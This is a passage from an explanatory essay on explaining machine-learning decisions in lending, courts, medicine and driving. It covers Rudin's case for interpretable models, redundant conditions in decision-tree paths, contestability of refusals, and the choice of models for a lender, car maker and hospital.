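Lawyers also need to know the limits of the engineer's answer. Whether a car's behaviour makes the manufacturer negligent depends on what a careful manufacturer would have done, and a solver cannot check that because no formula expresses it. An expert who says "the car was reckless" is claiming more than the proof shows, even if every query was correct.

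| | Banking | Aviation | Medicine (US) | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | The bank's own reviewers, then examiners; state or federal enforcers if letters are wrong | The FAA or EASA, or their delegates | The FDA for devices; the clinician for exempt decision-support software | The opposing party, its experts and the judge |
| **Evidence** | Model documents, validation reports, inventories; refusal letters in enforcement cases | Requirements, code, tests, proofs and tool qualification | Performance studies and labelling for devices; the stated basis for exempt software | Logs, disclosed records and expert testimony |
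| **What counts as a pass** | No fixed mark in the US guidance; "appropriately explainable" in Canada; accurate reasons under Regulation B | Every objective for the software's level | Safe and effective, or equivalent to an existing device; exempt if a clinician can review the basis | In England, no evidence of a fault; in US federal courts, reliable methods reliably applied when an expert testifies |
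| **Is the explanation itself tested?** | Rarely in model supervision; sometimes in enforcement | Yes, if it is a proof about the software; no settled test for learned components | Seldom by the FDA; clinicians judge whether it is plausible | Only if an opponent has the access and money to challenge it |
| **Dates** | US guidance since April 2026; E-23 from May 2027 | DO-178C since 2011; EASA's AI proposal from November 2025 | Decision-support guidance revised January 2026; AI device guidance drafted January 2025 | English call for evidence closed April 2025; US Rule 707 proposed August 2025, not in force |

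## Choosing the kind of explanation a decision needs

Regulators and courts seldom tell an organisation whether to prove its explanations or estimate them, so the organisation has to choose. The choice depends on whether a simpler model would work well enough, what people will use the explanation for, and how serious a mistake would be.

### Whether to explain a black box at all

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models people can read instead of explaining models they can't. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret, and an explanation as a second model that imitates it. A perfect imitation could replace the black box, so any imitation that can't replace it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black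 box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the black box in one case in ten.

A model that imitates another can also match its outputs while using different inputs. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, included race as an input, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. If so, the journalists found a pattern in the scores, not how COMPAS computes them.

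Models with many inputs also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. With a three-input model, about 3 per cent will.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that imitate the model. A sufficient reason or a confirmed counterfactual describes part of what a model does, so it can be exactly true without being able to replace the model. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, make this point about counterfactuals, which are true of the model even when a separate algorithm finds them after training. Rudin's argument is therefore strong against LIME but much weaker against proofs.

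### How much accuracy a simpler model loses

Rudin argues that accurate models do not always have to be complex, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. One example, a model with three rules, predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

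In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One of the prizes went to a readable additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes.

Rudin also offers a theory of why such models exist. When data is limited, many models often fit it almost equally well. If there are enough of them, and they differ enough, at least one is probably simple.

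More recent evidence mostly supports this. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an additive model with several black boxes. The additive model scored 0.8430, while two kinds of boosted trees and two kinds of neural network scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends mainly on complicated combinations of inputs.

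Black-box models are also improving. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a neural network called TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for boosted trees. Boosted trees are hard to read too, so this doesn't show how far behind a readable model would have been. But a readable model that performs as well as boosted trees may no longer perform as well as the best model available.

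An organisation can test whether a readable model is as accurate as a black box on its own data by training both. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. A stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model does equally well.

Comparing the accuracy of simple and complex models requires a sensible baseline. Freiesleben and colleagues trained two decision trees on data about 1,000 German borrowers. A tree with at most three tests per path was right 73 per cent of the time, and one of unlimited depth was right 68 per cent of the time. Approving everybody would have been right 70 per cent of the time, because 70 per cent of the borrowers were good risks.

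Readable models take longer to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. The extra training time matters little for a model that will make hundreds of thousands of decisions.

### Why a decision tree may still need explaining

A model that people can read may still give poor reasons. Suppose the lender's rule, which approves applicants with a clean record and either a high income or a long time in the job, takes the form of a decision tree that tests income first:

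| Path through the tree | Decision | What was enough | Unnecessary condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | Approve | Both conditions | None |
| High income, missed payment | Refuse | Missed payment | High income |
| Low income, missed payment | Refuse | Missed payment | Low income |
| Low income, clean record, long time in job | Approve | Clean record, long time in job | Low income |
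| Low income, clean record, short time in job | Refuse | Low income, short time in job | Clean record |

Four of the five paths include a condition that the decision didn't need. The refused applicant fails all three conditions and follows the third path. A letter copied from that path would unnecessarily give low income as a reason and leave out the short time in the job, which the tree didn't check for this applicant.

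Testing the payment record first reduces the problem. That tree has four paths, and two of them contain an unnecessary condition. No tree for this rule avoids the problem completely.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found that an average of 32.1 per cent of paths contained unnecessary conditions in trees learned from data by one program, and 46.9 per cent in trees learned by another. Even trees that an algorithm had proved optimal contained them. Removing them took well under a second per tree on average, so a lender has no good reason to leave them in.

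Rule lists can have the opposite fault. Suppose a list reads "approve our own staff; otherwise, refuse anyone with a missed payment". When the second rule refuses a customer, the missed payment alone doesn't fully explain the refusal, because the first rule would have approved a member of staff with the same record. As Marques-Silva points out, a full reason must also rule out the earlier rules that would have given a different answer.

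Redundancy in a tree's path is a reason to compute explanations even for simple models. It doesn't make the path false, as Marques-Silva accepts, and it doesn't justify returning to black boxes. Rudin describes a form of model that makes explanations easier to compute, a list of separate conditions, each enough for a refusal. For the lending rule, the list is "a missed payment" and "a low income and a short time in the job", which are exactly the two sufficient reasons. Even if a model had hundreds of such conditions, the lender could show an applicant one that applied.

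Readers can also misunderstand a correct model. Sokol and Vogt cite research in which people shown a decision tree tended to assume that the first input it tested was the most important. In the tree above, that would be income. Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, which is a good argument for giving applicants a computed reason instead of a picture of the tree.

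### What people will do with the explanation

A developer looking for a fault can use almost any method, because a false lead wastes only some time. Freiesleben and colleagues searched for counterfactuals in the deeper of their two trees and found an applicant whom the model refused 1,344 in credit but would have approved for 1,382. The developer needs a proof only to show, after repairing the model, that no such case remains.

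A refusal notice is different because the applicant will rely on it and usually can't check it. The lender should prove the stated reasons if it can, because if it only estimates them, every error in the method gives an applicant a false reason.

An applicant who wants a different result next time needs advice, which researchers call recourse. A confirmed counterfactual can provide this, but the one closest to the applicant's current details may not be the easiest to act on. Rudin observes that one person may find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and that the lender doesn't know which is easier for a given applicant. The applicant may not know either until they have asked for a raise and been refused. It is therefore better to offer several counterfactuals.

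Good advice should also make the applicant more likely to repay. Asking for 38 more would have secured the German applicant the loan without making repayment more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore describe recourse as changing both the decision and the outcome that the decision is meant to predict.

### When the applicant thinks the decision was wrong

Recourse takes the refusal as correct, whereas a challenge says that it was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues define two kinds of correct decision. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise, and let a decision of 1 mean approval. A decision is *normatively correct* if it equals y. It is *epistemically correct* if it equals

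d(x) = 1 if P(Y = 1 given X = x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

where x is the applicant's true data and τ is the chance of repayment the lender demands. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of that chance and the data on file, and either can be wrong.

The two standards often disagree. Suppose a lender demands a 90 per cent chance of repayment and refuses 100 people whose true chance is 80 per cent. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct, but about 80 of them are normatively incorrect, because those people would have repaid. ("Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is morally right.)

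Freiesleben and colleagues then rank four things an applicant might be able to show, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged whether the applicant would repay | Facts the model neglected |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one the applicant's true data call for | Wrong data on file; equally good models that disagree |
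| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar applicant | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar applicant | A LIME score that conflicts with common sense |

The two lower levels are poor grounds for reversing a decision, because most models are wrong about some people. Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can reach only these two levels, even when the applicant's common sense is right.

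In an artificial example, each applicant has a single score x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The lender's model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so the lender approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve everyone above 0.5. Applicants count as similar if their scores are within 0.1 of each other.

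- **Counterfactual.** The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 and would approve one at 0.26. Two people so alike should get the same answer, so there is a mistake. But the mistake is the approval at 0.26, and the refusal at 0.20 is correct.
- **LIME.** Around an applicant at 0.60, the model's estimate falls as the score rises, and LIME reports this slope exactly. A higher score ought to help, so the estimates are wrong. Yet the model approves everyone within 0.1 of this applicant, and all of them should be approved.
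- **Anchors.** For an applicant at 0.55, Anchors reports that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is approved. That conflicts with the sensible rule of refusing anyone below 0.5, and the model does get an applicant at 0.49 wrong. The approval at 0.55 is still correct.

### Whether a proof would do better

Replacing these explanations with proofs would not help, because the explanations are already perfectly accurate. An engineer could prove that the model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, but that would not help the applicant show that a particular decision was wrong. A formal explanation proves what the model did, but whether the decision was wrong depends on the applicant's true chance of repaying, which is not in the code.

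For some decisions, a written rule defines the correct result. French law, for example, specifies who should receive housing benefit and how much. If an engineer formalises that law correctly and proves that the program departs from it in a claimant's case, the claimant has proof that the result is wrong.

The use of a forbidden input is another exception. If a lender's model rejects a woman's application but approves it when only her sex is changed, that one extra run shows that sex made the difference, however well the model predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude such ethical grounds, so their results understate how much an accurate explanation can help someone alleging discrimination.

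### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An applicant has the most straightforward case against a refusal when the data on file are wrong. The applicant needs to see those data and have the model run again with corrected values. If the model then approves the loan, the lender can defend its refusal only by arguing that its own model may be wrong.

A formal explanation helps here by showing which corrections are worth pursuing. The refused applicant, for example, needs to know that correcting the missed payment alone would not reverse the refusal.

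Disagreement between equally good models is the second kind of evidence. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, changing only arbitrary settings, and all predict equally well. For one applicant, 30 approve and 70 refuse. Only one answer can be epistemically correct, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, if the data on file are right, the chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about someone is at least the share of models that give the less common answer.

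For a refused applicant, this 30 per cent bound measures how unreliable the lender's procedure is in their case, not the chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved the loan, and the applicant has lost nothing. The bound is a good reason for a human to review the case, but it doesn't determine what the review should conclude. Having many good models makes it easier to find a simple one, but it also makes some decisions arbitrary.

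The third kind is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. For example, a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts that show how the work developed. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with extra information makes, on average, no more normatively incorrect decisions than one without it. In practice, the decision-maker has no model that includes the new fact, so the student has to persuade a person.

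A readable model helps here because people can see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge and leaves judges to consider it. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that European data protection law arguably entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. They acknowledge the objections that training many models is expensive and that open-ended queries could expose trade secrets. A lender could limit the cost by training the extra models once and reporting disagreement only for borderline cases.

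### Whether performance matters more

Some people, especially in medicine, think this attention to explanation is misplaced. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and a program that outperforms radiologists in trials can find tumours whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

This argument assumes that the trials measured what they seemed to measure, though it is right that an explanation can't make a bad prediction good. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could help to predict disease without showing anything about the lungs. This shortcut would improve the network's score in a test on more images from the same hospitals, but accuracy could drop when a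 hospital bought new equipment.

Rudin believes that a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the shortcut. Testing the network at another hospital might also have revealed a problem, but not its cause. The cardiovascular study attributes the accuracy reported for such screening to a related problem, target leakage, in which some inputs reveal the answer. For instance, a model would seem good at detecting heart disease if its inputs included whether the patient already took heart medicine.

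A hospital should therefore decide whether to use a system based on its performance, provided that somebody has checked whether the system relies on shortcuts and tested it under the conditions in which the hospital will use it. The check for shortcuts can use rough post-hoc methods, because its purpose is to find faults.

### What a mistake costs

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that in high-stakes decisions even one false positive or false negative could be too many. No model of either kind can meet that standard, so organisations have to compare different mistakes.

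Suppose a lender receives 500,000 applications a year and refuses 200,000. A black box that is right 0.1 percentage points more often than a scorecard would get 500 more decisions right. But if the tool that explains the black box's refusals is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the lender would also send 2,000 people inaccurate reasons. Whether the gain outweighs the harm depends on the size of the loans and on what people do with the reasons they receive, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the black box is better.

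The lender also gets most of the benefit from better predictions, while wrong explanations mostly harm the applicants. Rudin sees the same conflict in companies that sell risk scores to courts, since a prisoner can serve extra years because of an error that does not harm the company. An organisation that considers only the effects on itself will therefore choose black boxes too often.

### A lender, a car maker and a hospital

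The lender should start with a scorecard or another additive model. The lending rule can be written as a scorecard that gives two points for a clean record, one for a high income and one for a long time in the job, with a pass mark of three. Proofs then need only arithmetic. An applicant with a missed payment can score at most two, so a missed payment is enough for a refusal.

The lender should also train boosted trees and compare the two models on recent applicants. If the trees are clearly better, it can use them and have a solver check each reason before the letter goes out. It should choose a large neural network only if the gain is big enough to justify giving up proofs for individual applicants. Whichever model it chooses, the letter should give proved or checked reasons, the data on file and a couple of confirmed counterfactuals. Applicants who object need the model rerun with corrected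 data and a person who can consider new facts.

A car maker can't use a scorecard for everything, because the car has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. Rudin reports some success with networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, and the car maker should try them, but it will probably need an ordinary network for much of this work. The car maker can keep the code that decides whether to brake or turn separate and simple enough for symbolic execution. Engineers can then prove before release that the car always brakes if the network reports a pedestrian ahead, and investigators can query the same code after a crash.

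That proof does not help if the network misses the pedestrian, so the network needs extensive testing in fog, darkness and rain. The car maker can use heat maps, which highlight the pixels a network relied on, to look for faults, but should not offer them to a court as reasons for the network's output. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on a single photograph look almost the same. The car should also log what the network reported, so that investigators can tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or the car responded wrongly to a correct report.

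The hospital may need different kinds of explanation for two programs. For a heart-risk score based on patients' records, it should choose the additive model, since the black boxes in the cardiovascular study were hardly any better. The doctor can see each input and its contribution, catch a wrong entry, and allow for something the score leaves out.

For a program that reads scans, the hospital should choose the network that performs best on its own machines and patients. Its engineers should use heat maps to search for shortcuts like the word "portable" before anyone relies on the program, and again whenever the equipment changes. Doctors should see how often the program is wrong for patients like the one in front of them. The hospital should not present a heat map to them as the reason for a diagnosis unless someone has shown that it is.
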